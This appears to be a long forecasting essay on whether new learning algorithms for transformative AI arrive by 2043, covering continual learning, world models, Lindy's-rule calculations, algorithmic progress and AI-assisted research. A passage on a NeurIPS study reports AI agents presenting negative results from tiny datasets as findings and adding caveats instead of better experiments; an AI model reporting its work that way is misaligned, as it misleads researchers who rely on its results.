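In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel himself gives the case against needing continual learning. If employees take six months to become productive, perhaps a model could hold all six months in its prompt. Patel assumes people hear and read 2,000 words an hour, so six months of office work comes to about 2 million words, or 2.6 million tokens. Several models could already take in 1 to 2 million tokens by January 2026, so the idea isn't far-fetched.

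A cache this long would take a lot of memory, though. At Llama 3's rate, 2.6 million tokens would take up about 830 gigabytes, six times as much as the model's weights. Each worker's experience would also need its own cache, whereas all of a company's customers can share one set of weights. Newer designs use less memory per token. Patel's deeper objection is that people compress their experience rather than keep a complete transcript of their careers, and he thinks compression helps them see what different situations have in common.

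Models also tend to get worse as prompts get longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on short prompts and then let customers use long ones. That is a training problem that a laboratory could fix by paying for longer training. But Patel takes it as a sign that skills learned on short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones.

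Written notes are a cheaper way for a model to keep learning after training. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reported in August 2026 that continual learning was still "entirely explicit", meaning that software stores text files and inserts them into the prompt when they seem relevant. The software can misjudge relevance. Claude's memory, for example, sometimes brought up a user's job search in an answer about fruit flies. Notes work best for facts and rules that someone can put into words, such as a customer's preferred invoice format, and less well for skills that are hard to describe, such as sensing what makes a video dull.

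Frequent retraining would put experience into the weights without a new architecture. A co-author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027* suggested in reply to Patel that developers might fine-tune a model every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real jobs. The developer would have to mix in old data to prevent forgetting, keep one customer's secrets from reaching another, and filter out users who try to teach the model to misbehave. These engineering and privacy problems are hard, but solving them would be more like improving a training recipe than inventing something like the transformer.

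### Networks that change while they work

Some researchers want to build continual learning into the network itself. The winners of the ARC competition used test-time training, which already changes the network's weights for each new puzzle. But their systems started from the same network each time, so nothing learned on one puzzle carried over to the next.

Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger frozen one. According to Transformer, the memory network changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens. Suppose an assistant expects a client to want a short report, but the client asks for forty pages. The prediction error is large, so the memory changes a lot. If the client asks for another forty pages the next week, the error is smaller and the memory changes less. The design avoids storing everything at full length, but the memory network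 has to overwrite old information to make room for new information.

Google published a related approach, Nested Learning, in November 2025. It lets different parts of a network change at different speeds, so that the fast parts can learn from recent events while the slow parts retain older knowledge. Transformer compares the problem to one that brains solve with separate systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly distinct, while the neocortex changes gradually.

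A self-editing model would go further and choose what to train on. After a customer complaint, it might write practice problems about the mistake, attempt them and train on the results. Patel considered a version of this in his 2025 essay and thought it sounded very hard, because the model would have to design a whole practice environment from a vague remark. A good programmer can build such an environment, and coding agents have become much better since he wrote. Judging whether the practice resembles the real job is harder to automate.

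Titans and Nested Learning count as medium-sized advances if they work at scale, because they change the architecture but still use neural networks and gradients. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The note-taking systems that Pathways AI described in August don't meet that standard, though a lab might be using something better internally. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks none of this is necessary, and that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

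### LeCun and models of the world

Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs on the view that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. He thinks that they lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how actions lead to consequences. His proposed design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A simplified version of its loss is

‖ f(y) − g(f(x), a) ‖²

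where x is what a camera sees now, y is what it sees later and a is the action in between. The network f turns each view into a short list of numbers, and g predicts the later list from the earlier one and the action. If a robot pushes a cup past a window, f can keep the cup's position and ignore the leaves moving outside. A model that had to predict every pixel would spend much of its effort on the leaves. But f could also reduce the loss to zero by giving the same numbers for every view, so the training has to rule that out.

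A robot with such a model can predict the results of possible actions and carry out the one whose result is closest to its goal. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved particular objects on command although it had not seen them before. This is some evidence that it can cope with new things, but moving an object is a short task with a clear goal. LeCun hopes the same approach will eventually let machines plan abstract projects, such as entering a new market.

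World models of other kinds have produced stronger evidence of sample efficiency. Dreamer 4, which the LessWrong post describes, learned a simulator of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised only inside that simulator and learned to obtain diamonds, a task that takes thousands of steps. It did substantially better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. It learned most of how actions affect the game even when it was given all the video but only 100 hours of keyboard and mouse records. EfficientZero V2 learned a set of Atari games from about two hours of play each and beat the human benchmark on average, though it did badly on some games that require long exploration.

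Byrnes objects that imagined practice is still practice. If a program plays 100 real games of chess and 39,999,900 in its head, he says, the forty million games remain an important fact about it. He is right if the question is how brains learn, but for transformative AGI it matters more how much of the practice is real, because mistakes in imagined games do no harm, while failures in a real café and car crashes do. Dreamer 4 is a transformer trained by gradient descent, so the missing advance may be a deep learning method for building world models broad enough for ordinary work.

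### Learning from experience, and Sutskever's age of research

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, want machines to learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human text. They think a language model mostly imitates what people have written and has no way to find out for itself what works.

One of their main tools is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s. A learner keeps an estimate V of how well things will turn out from each situation s, and corrects it at every step:

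V(s) ← V(s) + η · [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

where r is any immediate reward and s′ is the next situation. Suppose that a sales agent gives a deal a 50% chance, and after a good meeting raises this to 70%. With η = 0.1 and no immediate reward, its estimate for the situation before the meeting rises to 52%. It has learned something from the meeting without waiting months for a signature, so the method partly answers the complaint that a final score contains too little information.

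AlphaZero is the best demonstration of learning from experience, but it had a perfect simulator. A business can't replay the same week a thousand times to test different suppliers. Patel notes that learning where nothing resets and conditions keep changing is a known open problem. The basic algorithm for learning from experience is about forty years old, so Sutton and Silver's approach probably needs a mid-sized advance that makes it work with large networks in the real world.

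Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says the field now has to return to research, with much bigger computers. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That remark does not specify how large a change would fix the weakness, so it could fit an advance of any of the three sizes.

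Models learned to play the ARC-AGI-3 games within ten months of his remark, without any announced invention as significant as the transformer. This is evidence against the idea that progress in generalising required such an invention. The best test of his claim would be to give a frontier model and a new employee the same unfamiliar job and the same few corrections each week, then compare their performance after six months.

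## How often new algorithms arrive, and whether AI can find them

If general learning needs an invention on the scale of the transformer, the chance of getting it by 2043 depends partly on how often such inventions have appeared in the past. The record is short, and people disagree about which inventions belong in it.

### Large advances since 2010

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander listed the landmarks in the development of modern language models. Four of them date from 2010 or later. The table adds four more that a more generous list might include.

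| Year | Advance | What it made possible | On Alexander's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Modern deep learning | Training networks with many layers | Yes |
| 2014 | Attention | Picking out the relevant words in a long text | No |
| 2015 | Residual connections | Networks more than a hundred layers deep | No |
| 2016 | AlphaGo's mix of networks and search | Beating a top professional at Go | No |
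| 2017 | Transformer | Efficient training on enormous amounts of text | Yes |
| 2022 | Chinchilla scaling | A better balance between parameters and data | No |
| 2022 | Training on human ratings | Chatbots that follow instructions | Yes |
| 2024 | Reasoning models | Long chains of reasoning before an answer | Yes |

Over the 16 years, counting all eight advances gives an average of one every two years, and counting only Alexander's four gives one every four years. Counting only deep learning and the transformer gives one every eight years, which is generous because the count starts in the year deep learning arrived. Without deep learning, there is one advance in 16 years.

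Several of the entries are also hard to classify by size. Chinchilla scaling corrected a mistake about how to allocate a computing budget, so it looks like a better recipe. Training on human ratings changed the reward but not the network's architecture. Reasoning models could count as either a better recipe or a larger advance.

Alexander's list has only two entries from before 2010, neural networks in the 1950s and multi-layer neural networks in 1967. The 43-year gap that follows is partly due to the list being short, since it omits backpropagation, the efficient method of computing gradients that became popular in 1986. But the gap still suggests that the pace since 2010 may be unusual.

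Hindsight also distorts the recent part of the list, because an algorithm's importance can take years to become clear. In 2017, Google's researchers presented the transformer as a better way to translate text, and few readers could have known what it would lead to. An algorithm published in 2025 may look just as important by 2033.

### Lindy's rule

Alexander was answering people who think AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He accepted for the sake of argument that it needs one, and used Lindy's law to estimate how long the new paradigm would take. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more.

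The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose that the whole wait between two advances is T years, and that today is equally likely to fall at any point in it. Then the share of the wait that has already passed, t/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within s years if that share is at least t/(t + s), so the probability is

P = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote. Based on that age, there is an even chance of a successor within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning was 16 years old, so an advance that large has an even chance of arriving within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He concluded that even a believer in new paradigms should allow a 25% chance that the next one arrives within three to five years.

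The 2043 deadline is 16 years from the end of 2026. Putting s = 16 into the formula gives 64% for an advance like the transformer and 50% for one like deep learning. In June 2023, when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published, the figures would have been about 76% and 60%. The second figure matches their 60%, but probably by coincidence, because they argued from tasks that remained hard for AI and not from dates.

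A different assumption is that advances arrive at random at a known average rate. At one every nine years, the chance of at least one in 16 years is

1 − e^(−16/9) ≈ 83%

and the chance of at least two is 53%. These figures are higher than Lindy's because they take the rate as known, and "one every nine years" comes from a single wait that hasn't ended. Lindy's rule gives the same answer as averaging over every possible constant rate, with each rate weighted by how likely it was to produce nine years without a successor. Slow rates keep some of the weight, and they pull the probability down. On that reading, the chance of at least two advances is 0.64², or 41%.

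Two or more large advances may be needed, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders couldn't say whether one thing is missing or several. Any such advance must supply something that general learning lacks, and developers then need time to scale it up. The table shows how much these requirements could matter if, for illustration, half of all large advances were of the right kind and scaling up took five years. All the figures are calculated from the dates, not measured.

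| By 2043 | Lindy, like the transformer | Lindy, like deep learning | One every nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 64% | 50% | 83% |
| At least two | 41% | 25% | 53% |
| At least one, with five years to spare | 55% | 41% | 71% |
| At least one of the right kind | 47% | 33% | 59% |
| One of the right kind, with five years to spare | 38% | 26% | 46% |

The result also depends heavily on which past advance we count from. If reasoning models count as an advance like the transformer, t falls from nine to two and the 64% in the first row rises to 89%.

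Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks developers could now scale up a new algorithm faster than they did the transformer. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. He may be right about office work, since useful agents soon followed the first reasoning models. But a new method for physical work would also need robots and recordings, which a bigger data centre doesn't provide.

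He also considers whether the easy discoveries have already been made. In practice, he says, a field attracts more researchers as its problems get harder, and the two effects roughly cancel. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) supports the first of these claims, pointing out that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. It cites estimates that staff at the leading AI laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. That growth can't last until 2043, because even doubling every year for 16 years would multiply the staff by 65,536. Research effort can keep growing this fast only if most of the researchers are AI systems.

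Alexander's last argument slightly weakens his own arithmetic. He thinks laboratories won't risk trying a new paradigm while scaling the old one still works, and that if scaling stalls they will quickly try the proposals they already have. If so, the nine years since the transformer were not spent on a failed search, and their length is weaker evidence of how hard a successor is to find. But companies working on driving and robots had good reason to want a better learning method throughout those years.

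### A few inventions or many small ones

Looking only at the dates of advances treats them all as equal. Another approach is to measure the size of each advance, usually by how much computation it saves. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation is a tenfold gain.

By one well-known estimate, algorithms for pre-training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (the kind of network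 that came before the transformer), reduced it by a factor of only 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, which is too high because the improvements partly overlap.

That leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues found the likely reason when they trained networks of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the networks got better, from about 8-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. As an invented example, suppose two methods have the same error with one unit of computation, but the old one's error falls as C^(−0.10) and the new one's as C^(−0.11), where C is the number of units. To match the new method at C units, the old one needs C^1.1 units, or C^0.1 times as many. That is 10 times as many when the new method uses 10¹⁰ units, and 100 times as many when it uses 10²⁰.

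Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these measurements to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. By their trend, that was a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, though far below the largest of that year. The total gain at that budget is about 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with the transformer
- 3.7-fold from Chinchilla scaling
- about 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

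Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide them is by logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. A factor of 6.5 still separates that total from 22,000. Even if small improvements explain all of that factor, the two large changes would account for about 72% of the 22,000-fold gain.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow AGI, takes the opposite view, attributing the gains largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. It summarises earlier literature, whereas Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to separate the two. But those experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters, so the 352 depends on extrapolating far beyond them. The experiments also stopped at 2023 and left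 out better data, which contributed more than better models in Patel and Han's own small tests. Some small changes may also matter more than the computation they save suggests. Gundlach and colleagues note that a few save hardly any but make training more stable, which reduces the risk of a large run collapsing halfway and being wasted.

 The direct test would be to train an LSTM with as much computation as a notable language model of 2023.

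The experiments also change how to interpret the yearly rates that forecasters quote. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pre-training to 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. Over 16 years, these compound to about 660-fold and ten thousand trillion-fold. A steady rate can also occur without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large transformers with one later improvement, which splits the network into specialised parts. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The growth relative to the LSTM comes from one 2017 invention, the transformer, whose advantage increases as budgets rise.

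Reasoning models look like a modest advance on this scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the switch to reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, though the models cost much more to run. The largest training budgets grew about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase would ordinarily take roughly 20 months. This measure probably understates the advance, since language models without reasoning still did badly on the first ARC-AGI puzzles after years of scaling.

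If Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress depends more on rare inventions than you would guess from the smooth curves, which supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument. But an invention whose advantage grows with scale looks unimpressive in a small test, so the missing algorithm could already be published and not yet tried with enough computation.

### Programs that discover algorithms

Researchers have automated parts of the search for algorithms. In 2025, a Google DeepMind group that included David Silver reported that a computer had discovered a reinforcement-learning rule better than the ones people had designed. The method has two loops. In the inner loop, many agents learn to play games, each adjusting its weights θ by a rule with adjustable settings φ. In the outer loop, the computer adjusts the rule itself by gradient ascent, which moves φ in the direction that raises the final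 reward J of agents who learn by the rule:

φ ← φ + η · ∇_φ J(θ after learning with rule φ)

The discovered rule beat existing ones on a standard set of Atari games and also did well on tests that weren't used to discover it. People still decided what kind of rule to look for and supplied the games used to score it.

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, improves computer code much like the solvers that write programs for ARC-AGI puzzles. A language model revises the best versions, and an automatic test scores each revision. Genewein and colleagues recount that it has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to the circuits of production chips. In a small example of AI improving AI, Google DeepMind also reported that one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%.

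Agents have since done well at improving the training of small language models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such projects, including one in which agents beat the human record for training a model at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. In every project, a computer could score each attempt using few resources.

Testing a new architecture costs much more than testing a program with AlphaEvolve, which can discard a thousand bad programs for very little. If a laboratory has to spend $10 million to find out whether an idea still works at a fairly large scale, testing a thousand ideas would cost $10 billion. Cheaper tests on small networks don't solve the problem if the best ideas are better only on large ones. For reasons like this, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with running models efficiently than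 with designing architectures.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is also easy to score, at least for proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. AI made its most striking discoveries of 2026 in mathematics.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof consisted of some 17 million lines of Lean code, without a readable paper. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out, it can't confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

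The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, checked both the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran the proof through several independent checking programs, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false argument. Other tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have since cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and that this version has also passed independent checks.

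Other results of the autumn rest on weaker evidence. The table gives their standing as VentureBeat described it in late November.

| Result | Date | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: breakdown of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids | September | VentureBeat still calls it a claim |
| OpenAI and Nathaniel Craig: a step towards putting the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid | November 15 | Partly in Lean; Craig says major questions remain |
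| Alpöge and Claude: Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | Independently certified |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, separately: VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, differ | November 23 | Proofs pass Lean; in Anthropic's case, only AI readers judged whether the formal statements match the problem |
| Venkatesa Chandrasekaran and GPT-6 Astra: a quantum theory of gravity | November 25 | Unverified and contested |

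One certified proof is enough to show that language models can do more than rearrange what people have already worked out. Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude did parts of the work that he could not have done. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and made advances in areas where Alpöge says he isn't an expert.

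*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in early December that no human yet fully understood the proof. This lack of understanding is unsatisfying for a theorem but would hardly matter for a learning algorithm, since engineers already use networks they don't understand.

### AI research done by AI

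Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI development. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. People were involved in Claude's work in every area that Anthropic measured.

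Anthropic built this index from internal records such as Slack messages, and there is no standard method for doing so. AI systems also helped judge AI-made work, a risk that Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index measures the share of work rather than discoveries. Research and development includes tasks such as cleaning data and repairing a broken training run, and a laboratory could hand most of these to AI without changing who has the important ideas.

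An Anthropic test, summarised by gentic.news, gives more direct evidence about ideas. Models and people each chose the next step in a research session. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025, about level with people, and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is part of what researchers call taste, but a larger part is deciding which problem to work on for the next year. According to the summary, people were still better at that.

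OpenAI has offered less evidence. In July it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

Kirgis and colleagues ran the best independent test. They found two teams with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's research question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for computing and full internet access. The teams then reviewed the agent's papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

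The agents did all of the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

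Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading a machine's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But ordinary blind review isn't obviously better. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted papers. A repeat of the AI study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Stronger models were already out when the study appeared, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test them.

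The rejected papers and the Riemann proof are consistent because the tasks differed. Alpöge gave Claude a promising direction and a goal that software could check. The agents in the NeurIPS test had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they got that wrong.

### Feedback loops

If AI speeds up AI research, better AI should speed it up further. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. In their model, that happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

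(return to research effort) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The first usually stops a runaway, because ideas get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much agents speed up engineers, they get a rough figure of 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or about 0.6 of the threshold. At that ratio, a 10% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to roughly another 6%, then 3.6% and so on, for a total of about 25%. This feedback is substantial, but it dies down. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and they think the feedback has been getting stronger.

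*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a simpler model. It shows that progress can be rapid without being self-reinforcing, and that it can become self-reinforcing before anyone sees it accelerate. If companies learn from each other's improvements, progress can become self-reinforcing across the industry even though it isn't within any single company.

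Bottlenecks could weaken the loop. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it. If AI made 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% took as long as before, the whole would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the whole would go only five times faster. Computing power for experiments is another constraint, because AI researchers would have to share the same chips no matter how many of them there were. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models.

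### Whether a system can invent its successor

One objection is that none of this can produce the missing algorithm. If current systems lack general learning, and inventing a general learner requires it, then they can't invent one.

The second premise is doubtful. An inventor needs a way to generate candidates and a way to recognise a good one, and neither has to be as capable as the thing invented. Evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything, and the people who built AlphaZero could not have beaten it at Go. The reinforcement-learning rule that Google DeepMind found by computer was better than existing hand-designed rules.

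Recognising a good candidate is harder here than proposing one. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a built-in test, survival. Researchers looking for an algorithm that keeps learning on the job for six months may need six months to find out whether a candidate works, and AI agents that give up on their best ideas within ten hours aren't well suited to that. Simulated jobs could shorten the wait if success in them carries over to real ones.

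The argument also assumes that AI has to make the invention alone, but who has the idea makes no difference to the 2043 question. People can supply the judgement that agents lack while agents write the code and run the experiments, as Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The last row of the table of probabilities gives 46% for a constant rate of one large advance every nine years. If AI doubled that rate, the probability would rise to 71%.

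Nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether AI has had any such effect. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish the share of technical advances that come from AI, but none has done so yet.

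## The probability estimates and how they were made

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders picked their 60% by weighing a few considerations rather than by calculating it, and they thought it was optimistic. Two important inventions, the transformer and the generative adversarial network (in which one network makes fake images while another tries to spot them), had arrived within the first decade of running neural networks on graphics processors. Researchers also had twenty more years and would have far more computing power. But decades of failure at well-explored tasks, and the lack of even a clear statement of the problem, made it hard for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders to forecast "anything resembling 80% or higher".

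None of this is a reason to choose 60% over 50% or 70%, so the figure is best taken as a rough judgement that success is more likely than not.

They also expected AI to master some of the stubborn tasks they cited fairly soon. In a footnote, they wrote that commercial success for self-driving cars by the end of the decade would not surprise them, and neither would breakthroughs in commercial medical imaging. Sanders told a reader that driverless taxis seemed "decently likely" to be on track for wide use across the United States by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that if full self-driving is reasonably likely within ten years, its slow progress is poor evidence against AGI within twenty.

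The same expectation limits how much the later success of driverless taxis should change the 60%. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gave driverless taxis a 70% chance of working by 2030 and planned to raise the 60% to 65% if they did. The forecaster would have to lower it to about 48% if they didn't, because 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 48 ≈ 60. A forecaster who had thought driverless taxis unlikely to work should raise their estimate by much more if they do.

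### Ten steps to 0.4%

Each probability in the essay is conditional on the success of the steps before it. The last column of the table shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% | 3.8% |
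| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

Raising the estimate for algorithms from 60% to 100% would raise the total only to 0.67%. If the second step were certain too, the total would be 1.7%, and if the step on running costs were also certain, it would be 10.4%. So someone who thinks the 60% is far too low can still accept a forecast below 1%. It is also possible to reject that forecast without disputing the 60%.

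The second step depends on the idea that some learning has to happen in sequence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined an AI chef who bakes a hundred soufflés, improving the technique after each one. A faster computer wouldn't shorten the baking time. If machines needed as long as people to train for skilled work, algorithms that arrived shortly before 2043 wouldn't produce useful AI chemists and lawyers until around 2073.

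They suggested simulation, pre-training on records of people at work, and having many robots practise at once and share what they learn. Practising in parallel is less efficient than it sounds, since a hundred robots may all make the same mistake before anyone corrects it.

Christiano thought parallel practice would work well. He estimated that existing reinforcement learning might need about 10,000 rounds in sequence, with many copies practising in each round. At an hour a round, this would take about 14 months. Sanders replied that real-world practice would still be a bottleneck, and that companies very rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience. He agreed that the step would hardly matter if AGI had existed in 2023, but thought it would be an obstacle if AGI arrived in, say, 2038 and had only a few years to learn nearly every job.

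The 40% may also double-count part of the first step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that the missing algorithm would "definitely" involve massive progress in sample efficiency and massive parallelisation across jobs. Such an algorithm would already provide much of what fast training requires. If having it made the second step 80% likely instead of 40%, the total would double to 0.8%.

### What the 60% is a probability of

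Critics including Christiano asked whether the other 40% meant that no amount of computation would be enough. Sanders replied that the claim covered only realistic amounts of time and computation. He called forecasts above 60% "completely reasonable", but said he struggled to justify anything near 100%.

Christiano remained confused, because better algorithms can mostly make up for less computation, and vice versa. He suggested one meaning he could accept, that AI would solve roughly the tasks brains can solve if it had as much computation as a brain, give or take a factor of 10⁵ to 10¹⁰. On that reading, he thought failures by systems with far less computation than a brain gave little reason to lower the estimate.

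The driving example shows what he meant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. If driving takes 1% of a brain, it needs 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations a second. The figure used in the discussion for a car's computer was about 10¹⁴, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times less. By their own estimate, then, the cars also had far too little computing power.

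Sanders replied that their range of uncertainty about computation included 10¹⁴, at the low end. He added that cars with so little computation had taken over a decade to approach human driving and still generalised badly, which he thought fitted their view. Since then, Waymo's cars have achieved a lower crash rate than the human average. This suggests either that driving needs much less than 1% of a brain's computation or that the estimate for the brain is too high. Either would make the 16% estimate for running costs look too low, at least for tasks like driving.

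His definition also creates a problem for the multiplication, because it requires "realistic amounts of time and compute" and the next two steps are about time and the cost of computation. If the first step already guaranteed both, the total would be 0.6 × 10.4%, or 6.2%, about 16 times the published figure. That is an extreme case, since a system could learn with a realistic amount of computation and still cost $100 an hour to run. But the more the word "realistic" includes, the higher the next two probabilities should be.

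### The machine with impossible chips

Ryan Greenblatt was the critic who imagined a training run of 10⁵⁰ operations. In his plan, a network with well over 10²⁵ parameters would learn to predict what comes next in the raw bytes of all the data people have ever produced. It would also learn by reinforcement to play every game ever made. Developers would then fine-tune it on whatever tasks they wanted done.

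Greenblatt gave this exact plan a 50% chance of working with 2013 methods and an 80% chance with 2023 methods. He put about 90% on the broader claim that 2023 algorithms would be enough with that much computation. With the 2013 methods, he worried that the network might be extremely clever but nobody would know how to get it to do anything useful.

Sanders gave the plan a 0.0% chance of working on the first try, rounded to the nearest tenth of a per cent. He wanted proof of several abilities that prediction alone might not teach, including how to learn tasks that hardly appear in the data, and how to write a draft, reflect on it and edit it. Greenblatt's estimate of 80% allowed for preliminary experiments and some repeated fine-tuning, so the two were not judging quite the same attempt, but this explains only part of the gap between their estimates.

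Reasoning models have since learned to check and revise their work through reinforcement learning on top of text prediction. This answers one of Sanders's doubts, and it took a tiny fraction of 10⁵⁰ operations. But Greenblatt's 80% isn't an alternative to the 60%, because it assumes physically impossible chips. Someone could accept all his numbers and still think nobody will have affordable algorithms by 2043.

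### The case against multiplying many steps

Several readers accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster commits it by listing many stages that an outcome seems to need, giving each a plausible probability, and multiplying these into a very small number. The result can be far too low if the outcome can happen without some of the stages.

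They anticipated the objection and admitted that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". They argued that they had kept the steps general, so that no particular design had to succeed, and had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. One reader defended the method by saying that companies often estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the shares who pass each stage, with fairly good results.

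Another reader objected that probabilities can be multiplied only if the events are independent. That is a mistake. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens)

If A and B each have a 50% chance and always happen together, the chance of both is 0.5 × 1 = 50%. Using 0.5 for B again would wrongly give 25%. So the method is sound, but the forecaster has to imagine a world in which every earlier step has succeeded, which is hard to do.

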